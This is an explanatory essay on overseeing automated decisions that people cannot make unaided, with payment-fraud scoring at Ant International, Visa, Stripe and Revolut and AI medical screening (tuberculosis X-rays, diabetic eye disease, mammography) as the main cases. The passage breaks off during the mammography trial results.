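# AI decisions that no human could make unaided, and how to oversee them

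## What puts a decision beyond human capacity

When a customer pays by card, a computer system decides whether to let the payment through. At Ant International, a payments company, the system must decide within 250 milliseconds, a quarter of a second. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The system first looks up the past payments of the user, the card and the device, which typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. A model (a program trained on past payments) then uses that history and the details of the new payment to calculate a risk score, which estimates how likely the payment is to be fraud. This takes about 47 milliseconds on average. Other software combines the score with the company's own rules and returns a decision.

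Fraud scoring is one of many kinds of automated decision that people could not make themselves, or could not make as quickly or in the numbers required. Such decisions are hard to oversee because the usual safeguard against a machine's mistakes is a person who checks its work. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, defines human oversight roughly as having at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. But someone who could not have made a decision may also be unable to evaluate it. How serious this problem is depends on why the person could not have made the decision.

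### Speed, volume and discernment

Some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them. A person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so nobody can read a payment record in that time, let alone judge it. People often create this time limit themselves. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, gives the example of bank transfers in the euro area. Banks used to run their checks overnight, and the delay before settlement let them recall money once they had confirmed a case. A 2024 EU regulation then required them to complete instant transfers within ten seconds, which removed both the overnight window and the delay. Analysts were as good at spotting launderers as before, but they no longer had those hours to do it.

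Volume can also put decisions beyond human capacity, even when a trained person could judge any one case well enough. In much of social media moderation, for example, a person can usually tell whether a picture shows graphic violence, but there are too many pictures for people to check them all.

The limit of discernment concerns patterns that people cannot perceive or cannot weigh. A signal may be too faint for the eye, or every fact may be legible but the verdict may depend on more facts than anyone can consider together. Card payments are an example of the second kind. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the card network Visa, includes a sample of raw payment records in which a line gives little more than a time, a card, a bank, a merchant and an amount such as $13.24. A person can easily read that line but cannot compare it with the habits of more than 4 billion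 cards and accounts at over 150 million merchants. Han and colleagues point to a related difficulty, that a customer's history may look ordinary while the device or network location behind the payment has a bad record.

Discernment is also by far the hardest of the limits to establish. The time available and the number of cases can be measured directly. But to show that a pattern is beyond human discernment, researchers have to give good experts the same evidence as the machine and plenty of time, and find that the experts still do worse. Han and colleagues compared their model with two older models, not with fraud investigators, so their trial doesn't show how well an investigator with plenty of time would have done.

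Adding staff overcomes only the limit of volume. A thousand reviewers can judge a thousand payments in the time one reviewer needs for one, but none of them gets any faster. A group also can't see a pattern if no member can see any of it. Several readers who each catch part of a pattern can do better together than alone, so extra staff may help a little with patterns just beyond what one person can discern. Where volume is the only obstacle, using a machine is substitution, because trained people can do the work but there are too few of them. Overseers can then check the machine by giving experts a sample of the cases and comparing the decisions, which the other limits may rule out.

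### How many reviewers it would take

Visa's traffic shows how the limits of volume and speed combine. Yeh and colleagues put it at over 300 billion transactions a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this comes to some 9,500 payments a second on average, and more at busy hours. Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each:

- 300 billion minutes are 5 billion hours of work a year.
- A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year.
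- 5 billion divided by 1,800 is about 2.8 million reviewers.

The number of reviewers does not depend much on which transactions one counts. Visa's *Operational Performance Data* (2026) lists 332.4 billion payments with Visa-branded cards in the year to June 2026, and 274.8 billion transactions, including cash withdrawals, over Visa's own networks. The first figure gives 3.1 million reviewers and the second gives 2.5 million.

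Hiring 2.8 million reviewers would be possible but very expensive. At an assumed $50,000 a year each, they would cost about $140 billion a year. That is three and a half times the $40 billion of net revenue in Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), though less than 1% of the money that passes through the network. Spread over the nearly 14,500 financial institutions that work with Visa, they would come to about 190 people each. A society that cared enough could pay to overcome the limit of volume, but no amount of money would let a person reach a verdict in a quarter of a second. Each verdict would arrive about a minute late, with the customer still standing at the till.

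A machine can also narrow down the payments that people review. Ant International sets an intervention budget of 0.5%, which is the share of payments in which its system may step in. That share of Visa's traffic would be 1.5 billion payments a year, which about 14,000 reviewers could check. Visa alone employs more than 34,000 people. But the reviewers would see only the payments the machine had selected, and any fraud it missed would be among the 99.5% that nobody reviewed.

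### Measuring the errors

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system acts, for example by blocking the payment. A label later records what the case turned out to be, which shows whether the system was right. In payments, the label is often a chargeback, a payment that the bank reverses after the cardholder disputes it. Labels can also be wrong, as when a cardholder never reads the statement and a fraud stays on record as an honest purchase.

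With scores, a threshold and labels, one can sort every case into one of four boxes. The numbers here are invented, for 1,000 payments.

| | Really fraud | Really harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold (flagged) | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Score below the threshold (let through) | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system catches, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. The 32 harmless payments flagged are false positives. People in payments also call them false declines, because each one means an honest customer's card was declined.

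Accuracy is a poor guide when the base rate is low. This system got 966 of 1,000 payments right, or 96.6%. A system that never flagged anything would get 990 right but would be useless, because it would miss all 10 payments that should be flagged.

Precision also depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose fraud is ten times rarer, at 1 payment in 1,000, and the system still catches 80% of frauds and flags about 3.2% of harmless payments. Out of 10,000 payments, 10 are now fraud, and the system catches 8 of them. It also flags about 323 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Precision has dropped from 20% to 2.4%, so about 40 of every 41 customers the system stops have done nothing wrong.

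A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more fraud. If the system in the table flagged only its 10 highest scores, and 5 of these were fraud, precision would rise to 50% and recall would fall to 50%. An intervention budget forces the same trade-off. With a budget of 0.5%, the system may act on 5 payments in 1,000, so if 10 are fraud, even a perfect ranking catches only half. Han and colleagues measure recall this way, as the share of all fraud that falls within the top 0.5% of scores, and a recall figure means little unless the budget is reported with it.

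### In the loop and on the loop

There are two standard ways for a person to oversee such a system. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes this as the system making suggestions that a person validates or corrects before anything happens. A human is on the loop when a person watches the system and can stop it but does not approve each decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes such people as supervisors who step in only when necessary.

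Official usage is looser. The EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI define the human in the loop by a "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", according to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A reviewer with this capability need not approve each decision and may never intervene. Even so, the same passage, reproduced in full on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*, states that such intervention is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

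A person cannot review each card payment because the decision has to be made too quickly. Someone supervising the system, or "on the loop", can still watch totals, such as the share of payments blocked in the past hour, and shut the system down when they look strange. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes at length, describes the weakness of this arrangement. Companies install the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to make sure that it is working, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Operators cannot follow the computer's steps in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

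Her argument is about checking in real time, though, and some of the limits ease once the decision has been made. An investigator who opens the file the next morning can spend all day on it, so speed no longer matters. Volume matters less, because a random sample of a few thousand cases can stand in for billions. Discernment is the only limit that waiting does not ease, unless a label becomes available that shows what the case really was.

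### Three kinds of opacity

Checking a decision afterwards is harder when people cannot follow how the system reached its result, a condition called opacity. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse.

One source of opacity is secrecy, when the owner knows how the system works but does not disclose it. Han and colleagues withhold their model's detailed architecture and the way they built its training data, citing competitive and safety considerations. Yeh and colleagues leave out how their model handles new merchants, to protect sensitive information. Such omissions are understandable in a field where adversaries also read the papers. Another source is lack of training, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The last is complexity, which remains an obstacle even for an expert with full access.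 Burrell gives the example of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its internal parts do not correspond to the loops and strokes a person would use to tell an 8 from a 3, so inspecting them does not produce an explanation that a person would recognise.

Each source needs its own remedy. A court or regulator can order a company to open its files, and a citizen can hire an expert, but neither helps much against complexity. The model at Ant International has about 6.9 billion parameters, which are numerical settings fixed by training, and uses about 1.7 billion of them for any one task. Reading the active parameters aloud at one a second, without stopping, would take about 55 years and would not explain why a given payment looked suspicious.

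Opacity and the three limits can each occur without the other. A system that applies a short list of published rules to 9,500 payments a second works far faster than any human could, but it is not opaque, because anyone can redo the decision on a single payment by hand. The workings of Burrell's digit reader are obscure, yet a child can check its answers by looking at the digit. The real difficulty begins when they occur together, and people can neither follow the reasoning nor judge the result for themselves.

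### What "unaided" means

People rarely make important decisions unaided. A doctor looks at an X-ray, a machine-made image, and a loan officer may add up points on a printed scorecard that a statistician designed. If relying on such help put a decision beyond human capacity, nearly every modern decision would qualify and the phrase would be useless.

A more useful test is whether a person could redo the step from the evidence to the conclusion. An X-ray machine supplies evidence, but the doctor still interprets it. A scorecard replaces some of a loan officer's judgment, but the officer can repeat the sum and dispute any line of it. When a model with several billion parameters produces a risk score, a person can't repeat the steps that led to it and can only accept or overrule the result.

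By this test, a decision is not human just because a person signs it. The EDPS gives the example of Durham Constabulary, an English police force that began using a program in 2017 to sort suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as though it were deciding alone when operators rely this heavily on its recommendations.

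Although no one at the payment company can decide a single case in a quarter of a second, people there set the policy that governs the cases. They chose the threshold, the rules and the budget, and they had weeks to do it.

Few tasks run into only one limit. The entries under discernment in the table below are the least certain, and they may change as more trials compare experts with machines.

| Task | Speed | Volume | Discernment |
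|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Yes: a quarter of a second | Yes: thousands of payments a second | Probably, for patterns spread over many accounts |
| Content moderation | Mainly for live material | Yes | Mostly no: people can judge a single post, though they may disagree |
| X-ray reading | Rarely | Yes, where radiologists are scarce | No, for the findings that radiologists train to see |
| Heart-trace analysis | Only in continuous monitoring | Yes, for recordings that last days | No for common rhythm disorders; possibly for fainter signs |
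| Particle-collision filtering | Yes: millionths of a second | Yes: millions of collisions a second | Mostly no: physicists can study a single recorded collision at leisure |

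## How a card payment is judged in a quarter of a second

Suppose a customer buys headphones for $100 from an online shop that takes payments through Antom, Ant International's service for merchants. The 250 milliseconds start when she presses the button. Han and colleagues divide the work among a feature platform, which gathers the evidence, a model service, which calculates the risk score, and a strategy platform, which turns the score into a decision.

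The feature platform collects the details of the payment and some statistics about the business, as well as the histories of the user, the card and the device. It also looks up a summary of the user's links to other users. The company computes these summaries in advance.

The model service runs on a graphics chip and has its own limit of 120 milliseconds. It usually takes less than half of that, and 99% of requests finish within 80.16 milliseconds. The slow requests matter as much as the typical ones, because the slowest 1% of a billion payments is ten million payments. Fetching the histories and running the model typically take a little over 100 milliseconds together. The rest of the 250 milliseconds has to cover the other features, the traffic between machines and the final decision.

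### What goes into the score

A payment history is a list of events, each with an amount, some categories and the time since the previous event. The sequence part of the model uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, to condense each history into a set of numbers. It handles the user, the card and the device separately, so that a stolen card's normal history doesn't hide the fact that the phone being used has tried six other cards that morning.

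Ant International first trains this part without any fraud labels. The program has to match the early part of a history with a statistical summary of what happened next. The wrong options come from histories with broadly similar activity, so crude differences such as how often somebody shops don't help much. The company needs this kind of method because confirmed fraud is scarce. The training data for AlipayHK, its Hong Kong business, held only 732 fraudulent payments. A pretrained model given a tenth of the available labels placed 27.75% of fraud in the top 0.5% of scores, compared with 10.41% for the same design trained on all the labels without pretraining.

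The table part takes the current payment as a row of fields and learns which combinations of fields matter. A $900 payment may be ordinary for an airline ticket but strange for a mobile game, so neither the amount nor the merchant is very informative alone.

The graph part represents users as points and the connections between them as lines. A new customer with no record may still be linked to accounts that have one. But the company prepares the graph summaries in advance, so they may not include a link that formed a few minutes before the payment.

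Han and colleagues measured how much each part contributes by removing one at a time and testing the remaining model on a sample of past card payments. The 0.5% of payments that the full model scored highest contained 10.08% of the fraud. That share fell to 5.53% without the graph part, 4.36% without the table part and 1.79% without the sequence part. The results varied between training runs, by about three percentage points for the full model, so it is uncertain whether the graph part or the table part matters more. The importance of the sequence part is much clearer.

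Many payments have no history. In a group of merchants that included travel and digital entertainment, 76.91% of the payments in the test had an empty history, compared with 0.5% at AlipayHK. The pretrained model's recall was 14.34% for those merchants and 28.33% for AlipayHK. But missing history can't fully explain the difference, because recall was only 9.61% at a large online marketplace where fewer than a third of the histories were empty.

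### Who makes the decision

Ant's system runs on the merchant's side. If it lets the payment through, the request goes over a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the customer's card, which normally approves or declines it. The network can score the payment on the way, but its score is only advice to the bank.

When the bank can't be reached, for instance because its computers are down, Visa's stand-in service decides in its place. Yeh and colleagues explain that the model behind this service has to distinguish normal from abnormal behaviour by the cardholder and predict whether the payment should be approved or refused. The same network that usually advises the bank can therefore make the decisions itself for a few minutes or hours.

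Merchants can also block a payment. *How we built it*, a 2023 article by an engineer at the payments company Stripe, describes a fraud filter called Radar that assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds. Merchants that use Radar can add their own rules to allow or block particular payments. One purchase may therefore pass through several models and sets of rules that belong to different companies, and the attempt ends if any of them blocks it. The customer often has no way of knowing which one did.

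### When blocking is worth the cost

Each of these parties faces the same trade-off. Blocking a legitimate payment loses a sale and annoys a customer, while letting a fraud through loses money. If the model gives a reliable probability of fraud, they can use simple arithmetic to set the threshold for blocking a payment.

Here p is the probability of fraud, C is the cost of a false decline and L is the loss from a missed fraud. We assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

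- Blocking does harm only if the payment is honest, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C.
- Letting the payment through does harm only if it is fraud, so its average cost is p × L.

Blocking is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (C + L) > C, and so the rule is:

**Block when p > C / (C + L).**

If a false decline costs $10 and a missed fraud costs $100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9.1%. Of eleven payments right at this threshold, ten are honest. Blocking all eleven costs $100 in false declines, the same as missing the one fraud. Above the threshold, blocking saves money even though most of the people it affects may have done nothing wrong.

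The threshold falls as the potential loss grows. If C stays at $10, a payment that would lose $20 should be blocked only above 33%, and one that would lose $1,000 should be blocked above 1%. In practice C would rise too, since refusing a large sale costs the merchant more. C is usually the company's estimate of its own loss from refusing a payment. A driver whose card fails at a petrol station late at night may suffer far more than $10 worth of trouble, but the calculation excludes this unless someone decides to add it.

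Many systems can also ask for an extra check, such as a code sent to the cardholder's phone. Suppose this costs $1 in annoyance when the customer is honest, every honest customer passes, and one fraudster in five gets through. The average cost of a check is then (1 − p) × $1 + p × $20. With C and L as before, checking has the lowest average cost when the probability of fraud is between about 1.2% and 31%. The system should let the payment through below that range and block it above. A reliable check that causes little annoyance therefore spares many honest customers a refusal.

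All this assumes that the score is a true probability, meaning that about 9 in every 100 payments with a score of 9% turn out to be fraud. A model can rank payments well without meeting this condition. An intervention budget needs only the ranking, because the system acts on the riskiest 0.5% of payments, whatever their exact probabilities. But the number of interventions then stays the same when the amount of fraud changes, so during a wave of fraud the system will let through some payments that the cost rule would block, and on a quiet day it will bother customers whom the cost rule would leave alone.

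### How many of the stopped payments are honest

According to Stripe's article, about 1 in every 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. The article doesn't give the share of fraud that Radar catches, so we assume 60% here. A million payments would then divide as follows.

| | Fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 600 | 999 | 1,599 |
| Let through | 400 | 998,001 | 998,401 |
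| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,599 payments the filter stops, 600 are fraudulent, so its precision is 37.5%. It wrongly stops only one honest payment in a thousand, but because honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones 999 to 1, it still stops more honest payments than fraudulent ones.

Across all card payments the base rate is lower still. In the newest European figures, for the second half of 2025, Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026), citing the Central Bank of Cyprus, reports about nine million fraudulent payments of all kinds in the euro area, worth €1.9 billion. Cards accounted for 79% of the cases. The ECB's *Payments statistics* (2026) reports 47.8 billion card payments in the euro area over the same six months, so about 0.015% of card payments, or 1 in 6,700, were fraudulent. The rate by value is higher, at roughly 0.04%, because the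 average fraudulent card payment is about €100 and the average card payment is €39.

At that base rate, a million payments contain about 150 frauds. The filter in the table would catch 90 of them and still stop about 1,000 legitimate payments, so its precision would fall to roughly 8%. This comparison is unfavorable to Stripe, which serves mostly online businesses, where fraud is more common, whereas four in five euro-area card payments take place in person. The official counts also presumably leave out fraud attempts that banks and processors stopped.

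A much smaller number often appears in the news. The European Banking Authority (EBA), in *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), put fraud across the European Economic Area at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024, a total of €4.2 billion. That figure is a poor guide to the risk on a card because it includes bank transfers, which make up most of the value of all payments and include very large sums between businesses. People also pay so often that many can experience fraud even when the rate per payment is low. In a 2026 ECB survey of 51,551 euro-area consumers, which the Greek news site newmoney covers in *Απάτες στις πληρωμές*, 28% reported an attempted payment fraud and 5% had lost money.

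False declines are much harder to count than fraud. A successful fraud usually leads to a complaint from the victim and a chargeback. When a system blocks an honest payment, the customer may use another card or give up, and the company's records don't distinguish her from a thief who did the same. A company can estimate its false declines by letting through a small random sample of the payments it would have blocked. Stripe's article doesn't explain how the company arrived at 0.1%.

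European law requires payment firms to report fraud to the authorities, and the EBA and ECB compare the reported cases with the total number of payments. The comparison doesn't count honest payments that were refused. The 0.1% is therefore a company's own figure for a product it sells, and it is several years old.

### The trial at Ant International

The best evidence that a newer model can reduce fraud on live payments comes from a trial that Han and colleagues ran from 8 June to 14 October 2026. The company randomly assigned each transaction in a 30% share of the platform's traffic to the new model or to one of two models already in use. The older of these, XGB-Online, is a large set of decision trees that the company refits from time to time. The other, which Han and colleagues call SAINT-style, is a neural network for tables of data. Random assignment gives each model a similar mix of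 customers, merchants and fraudsters, so a difference in results is unlikely to come from one model receiving easier transactions.

Until 2 August the three models scored payments without intervening. Every fraud could therefore go through and produce a label, and the researchers could later check how much of the fraud each model had placed in its top 0.5%. From 3 August each model made real decisions under the same rules and 0.5% budget, and the researchers compared their chargeback rates, which are the money lost to chargebacks divided by the value of successful payments.

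| Model | Recall at a 0.5% budget, without intervention | Chargeback rate with live decisions, compared with XGB-Online |
|---|---|---|
| XGB-Online | 7.39% | – |
| SAINT-style | 16.52% | 12.66% lower |
| New model | 29.79% | 28.28% lower |

The new model caught four times as many fraudulent payments as XGB-Online, but chargebacks fell by only slightly more than a quarter. These results are consistent because XGB-Online missed 92.61% of fraudulent payments and the new model missed 70.21%, which is about 24% fewer. That is close to the fall in chargebacks, although recall is based on the number of payments and the chargeback rate on the amount of money. The new model's chargeback rate was about 18% lower than that of the SAINT-style model, the better of the two existing systems.

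Han and colleagues report a larger fall in their summary, 37.88% in the overall loss rate. This figure pools all the payment businesses in the trial and counts losses after the company has recovered money in disputes. The 28.28% figure covers card payments on the Antom platform during the stage when the models were making decisions. It is the better measure of what those decisions achieved, because the paper doesn't break down the pooled figure by stage.

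Even with the new model, about 70% of risky payments fell outside the budget. Han and colleagues publish neither the base rate of fraud nor a rate of false declines, so the number of honest customers affected cannot be calculated exactly. If fraud were as common as at Stripe, a million payments would include 1,000 frauds. The system would intervene in 5,000 payments and catch 298 of the frauds, a precision of about 6%. The other 4,702 interventions would affect honest customers, though some might face only an extra check.

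The paper's offline tests support the same conclusion. For three of Ant's businesses, it reports average precision, which is the precision of a ranking averaged over all levels of recall. The best result was below 0.9%. So a system that tried to find most of the fraud in those businesses would have to stop more than a hundred honest payments for each fraudulent one.

The online results come without confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how much they might vary by chance. It is reassuring that the fall in chargebacks was still 26.09% after the researchers adjusted for differences in the dates on which each model handled its payments. The count also stopped too early to include every dispute, on 25 October, eleven days after the trial ended, and customers often dispute a payment weeks or months after making it. Because the same cut-off applied to all three models, it doesn't bias the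 comparison unless they differ in how well they catch fraud that is discovered late.

All the authors work for Ant International, some as interns from universities, and the company benefits if its model looks good. It has said it is committed to independent auditing, but for now the results come from the company itself. Even so, a randomised trial with live decisions is much stronger evidence than a test on old records.

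### Other models of the same kind

Visa's TREASURE, a model built by Yeh and colleagues, has so far been tested only on past payments. It learned from a sample of about six billion payments made by 30 million cardholders between September 2020 and November 2022, with the last month set aside for testing. For each payment, it predicts attributes of the next one, such as the merchant, the country and the amount. It predicts the exact merchant correctly 14% of the time, which is impressive given how many merchants there are. Its predictions of what a cardholder is likely to do next also provide a basis for judging whether a payment is out of character.

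Yeh and colleagues report that TREASURE beat Visa's existing system at detecting abnormal behaviour by 111%. They don't disclose the measure, so the claim is hard to interpret beyond the fact that a score more than doubled. They describe these offline tests as one stage in a process that also includes a regulatory review and running the model in parallel with existing systems.

Another model from Visa, *TransactionGPT* (2025), joins three transformers: one for the basic facts of a payment, one for the hundreds or thousands of extra features that fraud detection may use, and one for the order of payments over time. Visa reports a 22% gain over a production model, but describes the measure only as critical to the business. TREASURE's reported gain is about five times as large, but the two percentages may come from different measures and different starting points, so they don't show which model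 is better.

Revolut, an online bank, draws on a wider range of behaviour. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records in 111 countries. The events include payments, movements within the app and messages from the bank. The model learned by filling in details that the researchers had hidden. In a fraud test, its largest version had 16.7% higher precision and 64.7% higher recall than Revolut's specialised model.

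These are relative gains, since Revolut keeps the absolute figures secret. The published number could mean that the new model catches 33% of fraud where the specialised model caught 20%, or 82% where it caught 50%. A bank would regard these as very different products.

Because the model works so quickly, it may have to score a payment before the customer's latest actions have passed through the bank's computers. Ostroukhov and colleagues also tested the effect of this delay. They deleted the most recent events, over a window as long as almost any delay they had observed, and found that precision and recall each fell by no more than 0.2%. Missing events seem to do little harm overall, though a fraud that depends entirely on the last few seconds could still go undetected.

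Han and colleagues compared several of these designs on a public set of 24 million artificial card payments made by IBM, using their own configurations of the rival models. With a budget of 0.5%, Ant's model caught 83.22% of the fraud, PRAGMA caught 72.12% and TransactionGPT caught 48.14%. With a budget of 0.1%, PRAGMA was slightly ahead of Ant's model. On live payments, Ant's model caught less than 30% of the fraud with a budget of 0.5%. Simulated fraudsters seem much easier to catch than real ones, perhaps because they don't react to being caught.

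### How fraudsters adapt

A fraudster learns from a refusal that something about the attempt looked wrong. In an example from Han and colleagues, the system refused a payment and the fraudster tried again with another card, from the same device and network address. After a second refusal, he changed both the card and the device. The third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first, before any investigator could have opened the case.

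The example comes from a group of histories dominated by this sort of evasion. In a sample from that group, 95.6% of the attempts after a refusal went to the same merchant, and the median wait was 4.8 minutes. In a comparison sample, the figures were 70.7% and 22.8 hours. Rapid retries are therefore recognisable even when the card and device change, but they don't prove evasion, because an honest customer whose card has just failed may also try another one straight away.

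Patient fraudsters instead build up a record of routine purchases before they misuse the account, which Han and colleagues call account nurturing. This exploits the payment history, the part of the model that contributes most. The model can still detect small differences between a nurtured account and a real one, and in Ant's tests the two kinds of fraud formed largely separate groups. But a history built to look harmless is weaker evidence than one that accumulated through ordinary use.

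Models go out of date as fraudsters change tactics. Stripe describes a shift from ordinary stolen-card fraud to a mixture that includes card testing, in which criminals rapidly try many card numbers to find which ones work. Its team meets every week to discuss new fraud methods, some of which it finds by monitoring the dark web. The company also redesigned its model to cut training time by more than 85%, to less than two hours, so engineers can try several changes in a day. Revolut's researchers limited their training data to 25 months, partly because older records may reflect habits and products that no longer exist.

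Better security moves fraud elsewhere. Since 2020, EU rules have required strong customer authentication, so customers must usually prove their identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. The EBA reports that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require this. Such payments differ in other ways too, so authentication may not explain the whole gap. The EBA also finds that fraudsters now often target payments that are exempt from the rule, or persuade the real customer to pass the check for them.

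### When the victim makes the payment

A caller claiming to be from the bank's security department tells a customer that her savings are at risk and that she must move them to a "safe" account. She logs in on her own phone, enters the right password and confirms the transfer. Banks call this authorised fraud, because the customer made the payment herself.

Most of the evidence that exposes a stolen card is missing here. The device is familiar, the location is normal and the payment history is the payer's own. The extra check, which let through one fraudster in five in the earlier calculation, fails here because the person who receives the code is the real customer and she wants the payment to go through. The model has only weaker signs to use, such as an unusual amount or a recipient she has never paid before. Many honest transfers, such as a house deposit, have the same features.

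The label may also arrive late or never. Someone whose card has been stolen will probably notice a strange purchase on the statement, but someone who believes she has invested money or helped a partner may not realise for months that it was a fraud, and may then be too ashamed to report it. Until she reports it, the payment stays in the training data as an example of an honest one.

This kind of fraud mainly affects bank transfers. Cyprus Mail reports that deception of the payer accounted for 70% of credit-transfer fraud in Cyprus in the second half of 2025. The average fraudulent transfer in the euro area was worth €1,800, about 18 times the average card fraud. The EBA estimates that customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, which is why reimbursement has become so contested.

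Some of the best evidence of fraud is in the recipient's account. An account that receives money from many strangers and passes it on within minutes looks suspicious, even if each sender looks normal. But the recipient's account is often at another bank, and the sender's bank may know nothing about it. The European Payments Council, an association of payment providers, makes this point in its latest threat survey, summarised in The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*. The council's director general said that no single institution can see every part of a fraud and called for banks to share information quickly and within the law. The survey also found that criminals use AI to write personalised messages and impersonate bank employees, which makes the deception more convincing.

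Since October 2025, payment providers in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the name on the account before a transfer goes ahead. SigmaLive's *Payment fraud losses surge 16% in Cyprus to €3.7m* reports that the Central Bank of Cyprus expects this to reduce fraud, but that the effect doesn't yet show in the figures. The check can expose a criminal who gives a false name for the account, but it offers less protection when the criminal gives the victim the real name and a story that explains it.

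## Replacing scarce experts and doing what no expert can

The right way to check an AI's decisions depends on whether enough trained people, given all the time they needed, would reach the same decisions from the same evidence. If they would, the AI is only a substitute for them, and experts can check it by grading a sample of its work. If they wouldn't, grading a sample proves little, because the experts may be wrong where the AI is right. Overseers then need another check, such as a laboratory test or a later event that shows the correct answer.

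Because experts disagree with each other, a fair test is whether the machine disagrees with them more than they disagree among themselves. The answer can vary within one task, since a machine may do no more than a competent person on clear cases but go beyond any expert on faint ones.

### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis is curable, yet 10.8 million people fell ill with it in 2023 and 1.25 million died (*Clinical outcomes of participants of a TB prevalence survey*). About a third of those who fall ill each year remain undiagnosed or unreported (*The performance of computer-aided detection for chest radiography in tuberculosis screening*). A chest X-ray can often show the disease before symptoms appear, but many of the places with the most tuberculosis have few people who can read one.

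Computer-aided detection software analyzes the X-ray and gives it a risk score, for example from 0 to 1. The score alone is not a diagnosis, so if it is above the threshold, the clinic tests a sample of the person's sputum, the mucus they cough up, for the bacteria.

In its 2021 screening guidelines, the World Health Organization (WHO) said that such software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over, in populations where the WHO recommends screening. The recommendation is conditional, and the WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. The WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains that the three evaluations behind the recommendation were too different to combine, so the reviewers could only give ranges of accuracy for the software and for human readers. The WHO kept the recommendation in a 2025 guideline.

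The market has grown since then. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* reports that the WHO invited manufacturers to submit their products for independent testing in 2024, and that six met its standards. But the WHO has not set a universal threshold, as *Beyond overall accuracy* points out, so clinics have to find one that suits their own patients.

Software that reads these X-rays mostly substitutes for scarce experts, since a trained radiologist can do the same work. Overseers can also check its readings against the sputum test, which doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. The software may even read X-rays better than people do. In a study of 23,954 people, five programs all did better than experienced human readers at spotting signs of tuberculosis.

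Clinics seldom test people with low scores, so researchers have little evidence of how many tuberculosis cases the software misses. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* describes this problem in a screening programme in Uganda, which asked for sputum only when the score was above 0.1. Someone with tuberculosis and a score of 0.05 would go home without a sputum test, and the programme would record the result as correct.

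### Eye disease and mammograms

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and a person may notice nothing until it is too late to save their sight. Regular photographs can catch the damage, but somebody has to read them. In autonomous screening, a clinic assistant takes the photographs and software decides whether the patient should see a specialist. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the results of the main trial of one such system, in 900 people with diabetes. The system detected 87.2% of the people with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The trial showed that a machine could do this without a doctor looking at each picture, and the US regulator authorised the system in 2018. The system also shifted some of the liability for a wrong result towards its maker.

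If 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease, a system with these results refers 87 of them to a specialist and wrongly clears the other 13. It also refers 84 healthy people. Eye specialists can check the system by examining a sample of the people it referred and a sample of those it cleared.

The best evidence on using AI in place of experts comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over part of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to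 9 and two read those that scored 10.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results, on cancers that appeared later.

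| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, while the number of false positives hardly changed. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women had found a smaller increase in cancers detected, which could have been due to chance.

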